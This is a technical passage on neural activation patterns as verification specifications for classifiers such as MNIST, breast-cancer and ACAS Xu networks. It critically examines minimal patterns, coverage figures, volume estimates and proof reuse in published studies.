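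OptAdvPrune needs the fewest calls, but it can leave the pattern almost unchanged. For the digit 4, it freed 13 of 712 neurons in 21 calls, while StochCoarsen freed 150 in 25 calls.

### What a needed neuron shows

Geng and colleagues give two conflicting definitions of an "essential" neuron, their term for one that a proof needs. In words, they define it as a neuron that can't be freed in any minimal pattern, which suggests that every minimal pattern fixes it. Their formula instead includes every neuron that appears in at least one minimal pattern. For the signature of (1, −1), N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₂₁ are essential under the formula, but no neuron is essential in the stricter sense because the two minimal patterns have no neuron in common.

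The breast cancer results show the same problem. OptAdvPrune's 61 neurons for label 0 include only 25 of the 31 that Coarsen kept. The solver proved the 61-neuron pattern, so the guarantee can hold without the other six. Either there are several minimal patterns, or Coarsen kept some of those six only because the solver ran out of time. For label 1, there is also a proof that doesn't use seven of Coarsen's 32 neurons.

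This also contradicts the paper's description of OptAdvPrune's list as an upper bound on the essential neurons. If Coarsen's 31 neurons really are a minimal pattern, they are all essential by the formula, and the list misses six of them. Once the solver has proved the list, it does give an upper bound on the size of the smallest proved pattern. (An earlier version of the paper gives the list sizes as 43 and 39 in its text, but its table already has 61 and 54.)

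When Coarsen keeps a neuron because the solver found an actual exception, at least one input satisfies every other condition in the pattern and gets a different class. That input may not look like a digit or a plausible patient.

Gopinath and colleagues' 11-neuron pattern for the MNIST digit 6 has a support of 3,904 training images, and so does another of their patterns for 6, which fixes only the ten neurons in layer 1. If those ten have the same states in both patterns, the eleventh neuron excludes no training images, and the proof would need it only because of inputs outside the training data.

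A pattern may also include some neurons because "on" and "off" describe each neuron's value so crudely. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that treating all positive values as one state may be too coarse to prove certain properties. Restricting one neuron to a narrower range of values might make conditions on several others unnecessary.

A minimal pattern may not list all the neurons that produce the prediction, although Geng and colleagues describe their results as "verified causal links" between neurons and predictions. The solver verifies only that a certain output follows whenever the neurons in the pattern have certain states, so a neuron can be missing from the pattern and still be vital to the computation. For example, {N₂₁ on} places no condition on N₁₁, but if we delete N₁₁ from the network, the sum in N₂₁ becomes −0.2·N₁₂, which is never positive. N₂₁ then never switches on, and no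 input gets class 1.

A neuron can also be in a minimal pattern and have no effect on the output. Suppose we add a neuron to the second layer with the same incoming weights as N₂₁, but don't connect it to either score. It is on exactly when N₂₁ is on, so the network predicts class 1 whenever the new neuron is on. That one-neuron pattern is minimal, even though deleting the neuron would not change the output. To find out whether a neuron contributes to a prediction, researchers have to change its value and see whether the output changes.

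## How large are the certified regions?

Freeing a neuron can only enlarge a pattern's region, but the extra space might hold hundreds of real digits or nothing except noise. Support and coverage count the data points in a region, so they depend on the dataset. We can also measure the region itself, either as a share of all the inputs that get the same output or as a volume. For the small network, all of these are easy to work out by hand. The last two rows of this table keep both inputs between −1 and 1, which gives a square with an area of 4:

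| Measure | {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} | {N₂₁ on} |
|---|---|---|
| Support among the five inputs | 2 | 3 |
| Coverage of class 1 | 67% | 100% |
| Share of the class 1 region in the square | 58% | 100% |
| Area in the square | 1 | 1.71 |

{N₂₁ on} is larger on every measure here. In bigger networks, the same pattern can look large on one measure and tiny on another.

### How many inputs share a signature?

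*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) uses a redundancy ratio to measure how often examples share a complete activation signature. If n examples have m different signatures, the ratio is (n − m)/n. It is 0 when every example has its own signature, and close to 1 when there are far fewer signatures than examples.

For the image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio was almost always close to 0, so a proof about one image's complete signature would usually cover no other image in the dataset. Gopinath and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that patterns of this kind "often have tiny support".

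Very narrow networks are an exception. He et al. trained 115 networks on MNIST, each with a single hidden layer of 3 to 100 neurons, and the redundancy ratio fell from nearly 1 in the narrowest to almost 0 in the widest. The ACAS Xu network, which has 50 neurons per layer but only five input variables, falls in between. The 5,532 inputs behind its 3,600 closed patterns have a redundancy ratio of 0.35, counting the first five layers.

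In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues listed 22 closed patterns for an MNIST network, with supports from 1 to 3,904 of the 60,000 training images. Half of the patterns cover fewer than 20 images, and only six cover more than 700. The largest covers about two thirds of the 6s. The network's width matters for interpreting these results. With only ten neurons per layer, the first layer has at most 1,024 combinations of neuron states, so many images have to share one.

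A wider network would probably not have closed patterns like that. In a fully connected network, a closed pattern that reaches the second layer must fix every neuron in the first. In a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 40 neurons, He and colleagues found that the first layer's states alone were different for almost every image, while more images shared the same states in later layers. This suggests that layer patterns from deep in a network are more likely to have high support than closed patterns are.

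Support is also a weak indicator of a region's size. He and colleagues found that the redundancy ratio of their MNIST networks was above 0.8 on randomly generated inputs, so most of these inputs shared a signature with others. They suggest that training shrinks the regions around real data and leaves distant regions mostly unchanged. To test this, they measured how far each region extends along a random direction. Regions containing real images tended to be narrower than regions containing random inputs. If this explanation is right, a region with hardly any data can be larger than one containing thousands of images.

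The random inputs may exaggerate the difference. They came from a ball of radius 1 around the all-black image. If "ball" has its usual meaning, a typical pixel in such an input is only about 0.04 from black, on a scale where white is 1. Inputs this close together might share signatures for that reason alone.

### The largest ACAS Xu pattern

The ACAS Xu pattern with the most support is from layer 5 and covers 109,417 of the dataset's 384,221 inputs, or 28%. It predicts the advisory "clear of conflict". The layer 3 patterns for that advisory cover 249,771 inputs without exceptions or overlaps, so at least that many inputs get the advisory, and the layer 5 pattern covers at most 44% of them. Patterns for rarer advisories are much smaller. For "weak left", the pattern with the most support in any layer covers 732 inputs, at most a tenth of those with that advisory.

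Gopinath and colleagues don't report the support of the stricter, 48-neuron version that Reluplex proved. If it is the same, all 109,417 inputs share the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so they have at most four different signatures in that layer.

Another of their proofs sets a minimum. Reluplex also showed that every input in a certain box satisfies the stricter pattern. The box covers these encounters:

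- distances from 36,000 to 60,760
- an intruder between about 40° and 180° to one side
- an intruder flying almost exactly the opposite way, to within 0.6°
- ownship speeds from 900 to 1,200
- intruder speeds from 600 to 1,200

The dataset has 195 clear-of-conflict inputs in this box, so the proved pattern's support is between 195 and 109,417. The box fills about 0.003% of the network's input space, mostly because its range of headings is so narrow. The pattern's region contains the box and could be far larger.

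Some of the other supports in the 2019 paper can't be right. Gopinath and colleagues list an MNIST pattern for the digit 0 with a support of 19,962 and one for the digit 1 with 18,735, but the training set has only about 6,000 images of each digit. If the first pattern guaranteed a 0, the network would have to mistake about 14,000 other digits for 0s. They also give a total support of 2,237,734 for the clear-of-conflict patterns in layer 5. Patterns from a single tree can't overlap, so their total support can't exceed the size of the dataset, yet this figure is nearly six times that size. The totals for the other four layers are between 208,136 and 249,771, so the figure probably has an extra digit.

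### One proof for 959 test images

The 2022 pattern for the digit 1, which Marabou proved for the whole input space, has the strongest coverage result with a clear proof. It covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Geng and colleagues compare this with 0% for ball specifications around the training images.

The 0% follows from the distances between images. A ball specification normally measures the distance between two images by the pixel that differs most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification*, an earlier version of their paper on minimal patterns, that the largest ball a solver can verify for MNIST has a radius below 0.2. Two images of the same digit are always more than 0.5 apart. In one example, the closest image to a given digit is 0.53 away (135 of the 255 steps between black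 and white), while an adversarial example is 0.2 away. Moving a single stroke slightly is enough to push the distance above 0.5, because it turns some pixels from black to white.

A solver can still check a ball around any test image once we have the image, and researchers normally use ball specifications this way. The pattern's advantage is that we can prove it before we have the images. One set of nine queries covers 959 images that played no part in finding the pattern, whereas balls would need a separate proof for every image.

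The digit 1 is probably also the easiest case. Geng and colleagues found that images of a 1 are much more alike than images of any other digit, and 1 is the only digit for which they report a proof covering the whole input space.

The abstract of the 2022 paper describes the result as verifying "a significant region of the input space". But the experiments count the test images that a pattern covers and don't measure the size of the region. Real digits are a tiny fraction of all possible 784-pixel images, so a pattern could cover 84% of real digits and still cover very little of the input space.

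### Coverage after coarsening

Coarsening raises coverage a good deal. Geng and colleagues report the share of test examples that satisfy each pattern before and after they run Coarsen, the method that frees one neuron at a time. The counts in this table are the whole numbers that match their percentages:

| Class | Test examples | Mined pattern | Coarsened pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 43 | 35 (81.4%) | 41 (95.3%) |
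| Breast cancer, label 1 | 71 | 57 (80.3%) | 67 (94.4%) |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 980 | 789 (80.5%) | 968 (98.8%) |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 1,135 | 966 (85.1%) | 1,119 (98.6%) |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 982 | 788 (80.2%) | 957 (97.5%) |

The later paper's mined MNIST patterns differ slightly from those of 2022, although both papers use δ = 0.99 and four layers of 256 neurons. The 2022 pattern for the digit 1 covers 959 test images, and the later one covers 966. For 0 and 4, the differences are 14 and 22 images. At least one step must have changed, perhaps the network's training. The 2022 proof for the digit 1 therefore doesn't automatically apply to the later pattern, let alone to its coarsened version.

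The coarsened patterns cover almost exactly as many test images as the 2022 patterns at δ = 1.00, which covered 967, 1,124 and 959 images of the same three digits. Coverage can't go much higher if a pattern guarantees a class for every input that satisfies it, because such a pattern can't cover images of that class that the network misclassifies. At least nine of the ten patterns at δ = 1.00 don't guarantee their digit, so a guarantee over the whole input space with the same coverage would be a big advance on the 2022 result.

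The coarsened patterns may not have such a guarantee. Geng and colleagues call a pattern a specification if they prove either that every input satisfying it gets the class, or that every such input inside a ball around a reference image does. They don't state which kind of proof the MNIST results use, and they don't give a radius or a reference image for them.

Coarsen's success weakly suggests that they used balls. For the digit 0, it freed 271 neurons, and each one required a complete proof against the nine other digits, which finished within minutes. When Davis and colleagues later gave Marabou half an hour for each of their pattern queries, it settled at most 20% of them. But the two sets of queries may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

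What the coverage figures mean depends heavily on the size of the certified regions. A proof over the whole input space guarantees that the network recognizes 1,119 of the 1,135 test images of a 1. If the proof holds only within a ball of radius 0.2, the same 1,119 images satisfy the pattern, but the proof covers at most one of them, because no two images of the same digit are within 0.5 of each other.

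Some published coverage figures also contradict the rule that freeing neurons can't reduce coverage. Geng and colleagues list two MNIST patterns whose test coverage falls after OptAdvPrune frees some of their neurons, one from 80.5% to 71.3% and the other from 85.1% to 76.5%. Coverage also falls for two classes of ImageNet photographs. Either the figures are wrong or the pruned patterns came from mined patterns other than the ones listed.

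### Shares of the weak left region

When a network has only five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, we can compare a proved region with the whole region where the network gives the same advisory. Geng and colleagues report that ball specifications cover 4.23% of the "weak left" region, while a coarsened pattern covers 32.43%.

This measure has a maximum of 100% and doesn't depend on which encounters are in a dataset. It also shows how much of the region has no guarantee, which for the coarsened pattern is more than two thirds. The figure for balls is harder to interpret because it depends on how many balls the researchers draw and where they put them. Adding more balls would raise the figure but would also require more proofs.

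### Estimating volume from one data point

For MNIST, nobody can map the whole region where the network outputs a 1. Calculating the exact volume of a single convex region is already intractable in high dimensions, and a pattern that isn't closed can have thousands of convex pieces. Geng and colleagues therefore estimate the volume with a box:

1. Take the training examples that satisfy the pattern, and choose the most central one as an anchor. This is the example whose greatest distance to any of the others is smallest.
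2. Starting from the anchor, raise one input value and keep all the others fixed until the pattern no longer holds. Then lower the same value in the same way. A binary search finds the two end points.
3. Repeat this for every input, and multiply the lengths of the ranges.

By this estimate, coarsening made the breast cancer regions 58,324 and 3,054 times larger, and the MNIST regions about 10⁸ times larger. These factors are hard to compare because the inputs have different numbers of dimensions. The breast cancer data has 30 measurements per patient, so a factor of 58,324 means that each range grew by about 44% on average, and a factor of 3,054 means about 31%. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a factor of 10⁸ means that each pixel's range grew by only about 2.4% on average. The individual ranges therefore grew much more for breast cancer, even though the regions grew by a smaller factor.

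In a more extreme example from their 2022 paper, Geng and colleagues point out that a ball ten times as wide in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume. But their proofs cover only the part of the wider ball that also satisfies a pattern, and the paper doesn't measure that part's volume.

A certified region can grow greatly in volume and still cover only a few more real inputs. For breast cancer label 0, the estimated volume grew 58,324-fold while the number of test patients in the region rose from 35 to 41. Most of the new space presumably consists of combinations of measurements that no patient has.

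The bigger problem is that the box might have almost nothing to do with the region. Take {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} in the small network, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and its area is 1. Two of the five inputs satisfy the pattern, (0, −1) and (1, −1), and they tie for most central:

- From (0, −1), x₁ can range from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 0. The box has an area of 2, and half of it is outside the triangle.
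- From (1, −1), x₁ can again range from −1 to 1, but raising x₂ at all switches N₁₂ on. The box is flat, so its area is 0.

Comparing two regions doesn't fix this. The region of {N₂₁ on} contains the triangle and has an area of 1.71. With (0, −1) as the anchor for both regions, the estimate is 2 each time and shows no growth. With (1, −1), it rises from 0 to 2.86, which is infinite growth. Geng and colleagues warn that an anchor in a corner would badly bias the result. Choosing the most central training example makes that less likely, but the data may all lie near one side of the region.

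The possible error grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, because the method moves along one axis at a time and never checks what happens when several inputs change together. If the region is convex, it must contain the shape formed by joining the end points of all the ranges, which in n dimensions has 1/n! of the box's volume. For two inputs this is a half, the same share as the triangle in the first box. For 784 pixels it is about one part in 10¹⁹³⁰, so the true volume can be smaller than the estimate by a factor far greater than 10⁸. It can also be larger, because a region may extend far diagonally but only a short way along each axis.

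If the region isn't convex, even the end points are unreliable, because a straight line can leave the region and re-enter it further on. A binary search might find any of the crossings.

### Bounds that do hold

The volume of a box that lies entirely inside a region is a guaranteed minimum for the region's volume. The largest such box in the triangle has an area of 0.5, half the triangle's area. Gopinath and colleagues list 20 such boxes for ACAS Xu, but 18 are flat, so their volume is zero. The larger of the other two fills about a millionth of the network's input space.

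Random sampling is simpler and doesn't need a solver. We draw inputs at random from the whole input space, run the network on each and count how many satisfy the pattern. With a million random ACAS Xu encounters, we could measure a share of 1% to within about 0.02 percentage points. The result is a statistical estimate with a known margin of error, and the region doesn't have to be convex. For images, often none of the samples will satisfy the pattern. If none of a million does, we can be 95% confident that the pattern's share of the input space is below 0.0003%, but we can't tell whether it is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

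Preimage approximation can bound a volume from above and below. The preimage of an output property is the set of all inputs that produce it. For the property "class 1 scores higher", this is the entire class 1 region. The method uses the straight lines that solvers use to enclose a ReLU. Within a box of inputs, these lines give a linear function that is never greater than class 1's lead over class 2, so class 1 is certain to win wherever the function is positive.

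Take the quarter of the square where x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between −1 and 0. N₁₁ is never below zero here, so it equals x₁ − x₂. The sum in N₁₂ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so N₁₂ is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. Carrying these bounds through the second layer gives

> y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.845x₁ − 1.255x₂ − 0.3.

The right-hand side is positive everywhere except in a small triangle next to the origin. This proves that class 1 wins on an area of at least 0.958, out of the quarter's total area of 1. The true area is 1, because class 1 fails to win only at the origin. A second linear function that is never less than the lead would give an upper bound in the same way. Splitting the quarter into smaller boxes would bring the two bounds closer together, and adding up the bounds for all the boxes would bound the area of the whole class 1 region.

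The same calculation works for a pattern's region if we replace the lead with the sums of the neurons that the pattern fixes. An input is certain to satisfy the pattern if the lower bound is positive for every "on" neuron and the upper bound is zero or less for every "off" neuron. For ACAS Xu, this would be a practical alternative to the box estimate, since halving all five input ranges produces only 32 boxes. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes, so a program could split only a few pixels' ranges, and the bounds would be much looser.

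## Does a proved pattern show that the network is right?

A proof establishes only which class the network gives to the inputs in a certified region, however large the region is, and that class may be wrong. Proving that the network is right would require a definition of the right answer. For many neural network tasks, nobody has such a definition, and Geng and colleagues propose activation patterns as a substitute.

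### The case for patterns as definitions

The missing definition is the chicken-and-egg problem that Geng and colleagues raised. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for specifying and verifying machine learning systems, says that full specifications are often impractical, if not impossible, in such settings. Researchers instead use ball specifications, which need only a labelled image and a radius.

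Geng and colleagues (2024) treat drawing balls around known images as a learning algorithm for specifications. They say it overfits badly, because the balls cover the training images and almost nothing else. They want a specification that generalizes to new images, as a good classifier does. Two images of a 1 can differ greatly in their pixels and still put most of the network's neurons in the same states, so the researchers describe the class by those states. They would call a single pattern a "machine-checkable definition" of the digit if it covered every 1 and a solver proved that it guarantees the output 1. Their candidate is the proved pattern for 1, which covers 84% of the test images of that digit.

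Another weakness of ball specifications is that they assume every image in the ball belongs to the same class as the image at the centre. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this by altering MNIST images to look like another digit, then asking people what they saw. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, people saw a new digit in 21% of the images altered by a program and 26% of those altered by hand. With changes of up to 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

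They then tested a network with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the images altered by hand, its answers matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, and the network's answer stayed the same, as proved, but the alterations had changed the digit, so the ball specification required the wrong answer for those images.

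A better measure of distance won't easily solve this. An ideal distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because we could use it to classify any image by its nearest labelled example. Similarly, a pattern that covered all 1s and nothing else would be a perfect test for 1s, and Geng and colleagues accept that such a pattern is usually unattainable.

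### Definitions that don't overlap

If patterns are to define digits, no image should match the patterns of two different digits, a requirement Geng and colleagues call non-ambiguity. Similar patterns can still meet it, because no image can match both if one marks a neuron on and the other marks it off. At δ = 0.99, each digit's pattern shares between 83% and 91% of its neurons with the most similar pattern for another digit.

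The solver results showed that the MNIST patterns fail this requirement at δ = 1.00 and meet it for all 45 pairs at δ = 0.99. Non-ambiguity is necessary for patterns to guarantee their digits, but it isn't sufficient. In the small network, no input matches both {N₁₂ on} and {N₁₂ off}, yet neither pattern guarantees a class. For MNIST at δ = 0.99, Marabou found an input within 0.3 per pixel of an image that the network classifies as a 9. This input matches the pattern for 9, but the network scores it at least as high for 4 as for 9. The pattern for 9 therefore doesn't guarantee a 9, even though it overlaps with no other digit's pattern.

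Non-ambiguity also doesn't depend on which digit each pattern belongs to. If we shuffled the digit labels of the ten patterns, the patterns would still not overlap.

### The class comes from the network

For a pattern to show that the network is right, it would have to satisfy

> for every input X, σ(X) implies that X really is a 1.

The solver proves only that σ(X) implies that the network outputs a 1. To conclude that the inputs in the region really are 1s, we would have to assume that the network is right about them, which is what we wanted to show. The 2024 paper's introduction says that data covered by a verified pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class", but its formal definition requires only that the network predict that class.

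Suppose we swap the small network's two output scores, so that it gives class 2 wherever it used to give class 1. The hidden neurons don't change, but {N₂₁ on} now guarantees class 2. A decision tree trained on the network's own outputs would find this pattern, and a solver would prove it as easily as before. The proof would not show that the network is now wrong on almost every input.

Counting would reveal this fault because it groups inputs by the dataset's labels. It would still produce {N₁₁ on, N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off} for class 1, and the solver would immediately return an exception. NAPs therefore contain some information from outside the network. But the labels cover only the images in the dataset, and the region also contains unlabelled inputs. If the network classifies some unusual style of 7 as a 1, those 7s can lie inside the region for 1 without affecting the proof.

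Geng and colleagues show a possible example, a test image that matches the pattern for 1 but is labelled 7. They describe the pattern as verified, but by their own counts no test image of another digit matches the pattern they proved for 1. The pattern in question is probably the looser, unproved one at δ = 1.00, which eight images of other digits match. If a proved pattern for 1 did contain a 7, the proof would still be valid, and it would show that the network gets that image wrong.

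Geng and colleagues argue that the labels are at fault. Their appendix shows misclassified test images that match the pattern for the network's answer, and they argue that many of these look more like that answer than like the label. They may well be right, since a hastily written 7 can look just like a 1. But someone has to look at the image to decide, so the standard of correctness is that person's judgement rather than the pattern.

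### Inputs that don't mean anything

A proof over the whole input space also covers images that look like static, if they match the pattern. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of a network had nearly the same values as it had for a natural photograph. The network then gave both images the same class. When people sorted the adjusted images into 16 categories, they did little better than chance on those made using the latest layers of ten object recognition networks. Many of the images still looked like noise.

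An input that exactly reproduces the photograph's values in a layer also reproduces the on/off states there, so it satisfies every pattern in that layer that the photograph satisfies. The match in these experiments was very close but not exact, so a few neurons near zero may have differed. The networks were also far larger than the ones in the pattern proofs. A NAP excludes some of these inputs because it also fixes neurons in earlier layers, where the photograph and the adjusted noise can differ. Still, a pattern in a late layer that covers a whole class very likely also covers many images that look like static.

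Whether this matters depends on what we use the pattern for. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that a specification should cover only inputs the network could receive in normal operation, since there is no reason to require particular behaviour elsewhere. On that view, labelling static as a 1 isn't an error. But if static satisfies the pattern, the pattern isn't a definition of a 1. They also note that realistic inputs usually have no precise mathematical description, so researchers approximate them with balls around known examples.

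### Combining a ball with a pattern

Geng and colleagues tried verifying networks on inputs that lie within ε of a reference image and also match the activation pattern for its class. The distance limit keeps the inputs close to a real image, and the pattern can exclude adversarial examples within that distance. Fixing neurons' activation states also makes proofs easier, so proofs can use a larger ε.

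For MNIST, they took seven images from the 2021 verification contest with known adversarial examples within the contest's radius of at most 0.05. Adding the pattern at δ = 1.00 gave a complete proof for one of the seven at ε = 0.05. With δ = 0.99, they proved all seven at that radius and six at ε = 0.3. The proof failed for the image of a 9, where Marabou excluded three rival digits, timed out on five and found the exception for 4. Two of the six successful proofs add nothing to an earlier one, because they were for images of a 1 on the network where the pattern for 1 already had a proof for the whole input space.

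For CIFAR-10, they used seven images and a network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. The table shows how many of the seven they could prove:

| Ball radius ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

(The middle cell should be 4. The solver timed out on two images there but succeeded on the same two in the larger ball, which contains the smaller one.) Each of these proofs excludes only one wrong class, the next in the dataset's numbering, whereas the MNIST proofs exclude all nine.

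The network still isn't robust in the larger balls. Geng and colleagues chose the images because each had an adversarial example nearby, and enlarging the ball doesn't remove it. The query leaves out the adversarial example because it doesn't match the pattern. The proof shows that an attack within the ball can produce a class the solver has excluded only by changing the state of at least one neuron that the pattern fixes.

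The small network shows the difference. The input (0, −1) gets class 1 and matches the pattern {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}. The ball of radius 0.5 around it is a square with an area of 1, and all of it matches the pattern except for one corner point. The ball of radius 5 has an area of 100 and contains (4, 3), which gets class 2, so the network isn't robust there. The combined query still succeeds because (4, 3) switches N₁₂ on and therefore doesn't match the pattern. The part of this ball that matches the pattern has an area of 35, so the certified set is only about 35 times larger than before, although the ball is 100 times larger.

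Likewise, the 10³⁰⁷²-fold gain for CIFAR-10 is the growth of the ball, not of the certified set. If the pattern's region already fitted inside the smaller ball, the certified set wouldn't grow at all.

The certified set could even be empty. The definition requires the network to classify the reference image correctly but doesn't require the image to match the pattern. The input (1, 0), for example, gets class 1 but switches N₁₂ on, and so does every other input within 0.4 of it. A combined query for that ball and {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} would succeed without covering any inputs. On MNIST, only 8% of test images match their digit's pattern at δ = 0.90, the setting that gave the best CIFAR-10 results. Geng and colleagues report no coverage for CIFAR-10 and don't say whether the seven images match their patterns, so some of those proofs may be empty.

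### Certifying one prediction at a time

A pattern could be useful without being a definition. Geng and colleagues suggest that a match could certify a single prediction. Running the network already produces every neuron's state, so the check takes almost no extra computation. A system could accept the prediction when the input matches the pattern for the predicted class, and refer everything else to a person or a slower program. Gopinath and colleagues built a similar check into Prophecy, which can mark new predictions as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

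The MNIST counts show roughly how this would work. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 of the 10,000 test images match a pattern, and because of non-ambiguity none matches two. The match is wrong for 24 of them, or 0.3%. The system would refer the other 2,161 images. All 959 images that match for the digit 1 are 1s. If new images come from the same source as the test set, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of those that match for the digit 1 will be something else.

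These figures are good, but they are measurements and would be the same without a proof. For a single input, we can see which class the network outputs by running it. If an input matched the pattern for 1 and the network classified it as a 7, the system could detect the disagreement and refer the image. With the proof, we know in advance that this will never happen for the digit 1. That is worth knowing about the network, but it doesn't make an accepted prediction more likely to be correct.

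The proof also doesn't prevent an attacker from altering a 1 to match the pattern for 7, in which case the system would accept it as a 7.

### Requirements from outside the network

Engineers can sometimes say what a network should do without looking inside it. Cordeiro and colleagues use ACAS Xu as their main example. Its designers wrote nine properties, one of which requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. The designers chose both the condition and the required output, so a proof would show that the network is right in those encounters, as far as their judgement can be trusted. A pattern can serve as an intermediate step in such a proof, but the requirement doesn't come from the pattern.

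Rules like this are harder to write for images. People can state requirements in terms of features, such as "an image with a horizontal bar across the top isn't a 1", and Gopinath and colleagues have used human-named features instead of classes as output properties. But no formula defines which images have such a bar, so a solver can't check the rule directly. A second network could detect the bar, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

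An older program can also supply requirements. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied Pensieve, a network that chooses one of six bit rates for the next few seconds of a streamed video. Engineers trusted two older, conventional algorithms that did the same job. The researchers recorded what both algorithms chose in many situations, grouped similar situations into boxes, and allowed only the bit rates that the algorithms had chosen in each box. Under one of the 30 resulting requirements, only the two lowest bit rates are acceptable when four to five seconds of video are stored and recent downloads have been slow.

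They then gave the α,β-CROWN solver ten minutes for each requirement on three versions of the network. The last column shows how often each network met the requirements that applied to it on recorded test data:

| Network | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Met on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 | 97% |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 | 98% |

All three networks look reliable on the recorded data, but the solver found violations of most requirements. In a separate attack on the large network, it chose the highest bit rate even though only one four-second piece of video was stored and the last download had been slow. One of the older algorithms would have chosen the lowest.

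A violation isn't always a mistake, though. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the requirements as guidance, because the network is meant to do better than the two older algorithms. One of them breaks the requirements in 13% of the recorded situations where they apply.

Even so, breaking one of these requirements can be evidence against a network, which is usually not true of mined patterns. When a solver finds an exception to a mined pattern, researchers make the pattern stricter or discard it rather than change the network. Chaudhary and colleagues draw the same contrast with NAPs. Their requirements apply to any network that does the job, and someone who knows about video streaming can check whether they make sense. *AutoSpec* (2024), which presents another tool for generating specifications, calls NAPs "candidate specifications", which is a fair description until someone compares them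 with an outside standard.

### What the field now asks of a specification

In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues listed several faults in VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries. It had no formal definition of what a query means, it couldn't refer to a dataset, and it couldn't express conditions on hidden neurons. People who wanted to check an activation pattern therefore had to use a solver's own interface, as Geng and colleagues did with Marabou.

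*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) fixes the first and last of these. A query in the new version can name a hidden layer and set conditions on its values, so a pattern can be written as a list of conditions, such as one neuron being greater than zero and another equal to zero. The query must also state which kind of numbers it is about. A solver may treat the network as a function on real numbers only if the query's author explicitly declares this, acknowledging that the result may not hold for the floating-point network that runs in practice. All the pattern proofs described so far would need this declaration.

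Roy and colleagues want a query to constrain the function that a network computes, not how a particular file stores it, so that engineers can reorganize or re-export a model without rewriting its specification. Conditions on hidden layers don't fit this aim well, because each one must name a value inside a specific model file.

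## Can a proved pattern be reused?

A proof that a pattern guarantees an output could help to prove many different requirements, because it isn't specific to one set of inputs. But it does depend on the network's weights, so it no longer applies once engineers retrain or compress the network.

### One pattern in several proofs

The ACAS Xu requirements have the form "A implies B", where A describes some encounters and B is the required advisory. Gopinath and colleagues split the proof in two at a hidden layer, with a layer pattern σ as the intermediate statement:

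> If A implies σ, and σ implies B, then A implies B.

The proof that A implies σ needs only the layers up to σ's layer. The proof that σ implies B doesn't involve A, so it can support any other requirement whose conclusion is B.

In the small network, let A be the box where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −1 and 0. In A, N₁₁ is at least 0.5 and N₁₂ is at most 1, so the sum in N₂₁ is at least 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, and N₂₁ is on. Since {N₂₁ on} guarantees class 1, every input in A gets class 1. To prove the same for another box, we would only have to show that N₂₁ is on for every input in it.

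The pattern must be strict enough to guarantee B but loose enough to contain all of A. The pattern {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} also guarantees class 1, but it doesn't cover the whole box, because (1, 0) is in the box and switches N₁₂ on. The proof therefore needs a different pattern, though "A implies B" may still be true.

Gopinath and colleagues tried the method on three requirements, each with "clear of conflict" as B. For each, they chose the mined pattern that covered the most dataset inputs in A, which was always the large layer 5 pattern with a support of 109,417.

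| | Encounters in A | Inputs in A that the pattern covers | Direct proof | Proof using patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | distant, intruder to one side, nearly opposite headings, both fast | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Property 2 | 12,000 to 62,000 apart, intruder to either side, nearly opposite headings, almost any speeds | 5,276 of 7,618 | no answer after 12 hours | 1 hour, plus parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
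| Property 3 | over 55,947 apart, any angle and heading, fast ownship, slow intruder | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, plus parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only Property 1 follows the rule. Its 7 minutes include 5 for the proof for the strengthened pattern, which fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, and 2 for a proof that every encounter in A produces that pattern. The second proof has to show that each of the 48 neurons keeps the same state throughout A, which is easier when A is narrow, as it is here.

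For Properties 2 and 3, A doesn't imply the pattern, because the dataset contains exceptions. Gopinath and colleagues therefore split A into cases. They collected the on/off states of the first five layers for each dataset input in A that produces the pattern. For each resulting closed pattern σᵢ, they proved that A and σᵢ together imply B. They then computed a box inside each σᵢ, divided the rest of A into pieces and proved B directly on each piece.

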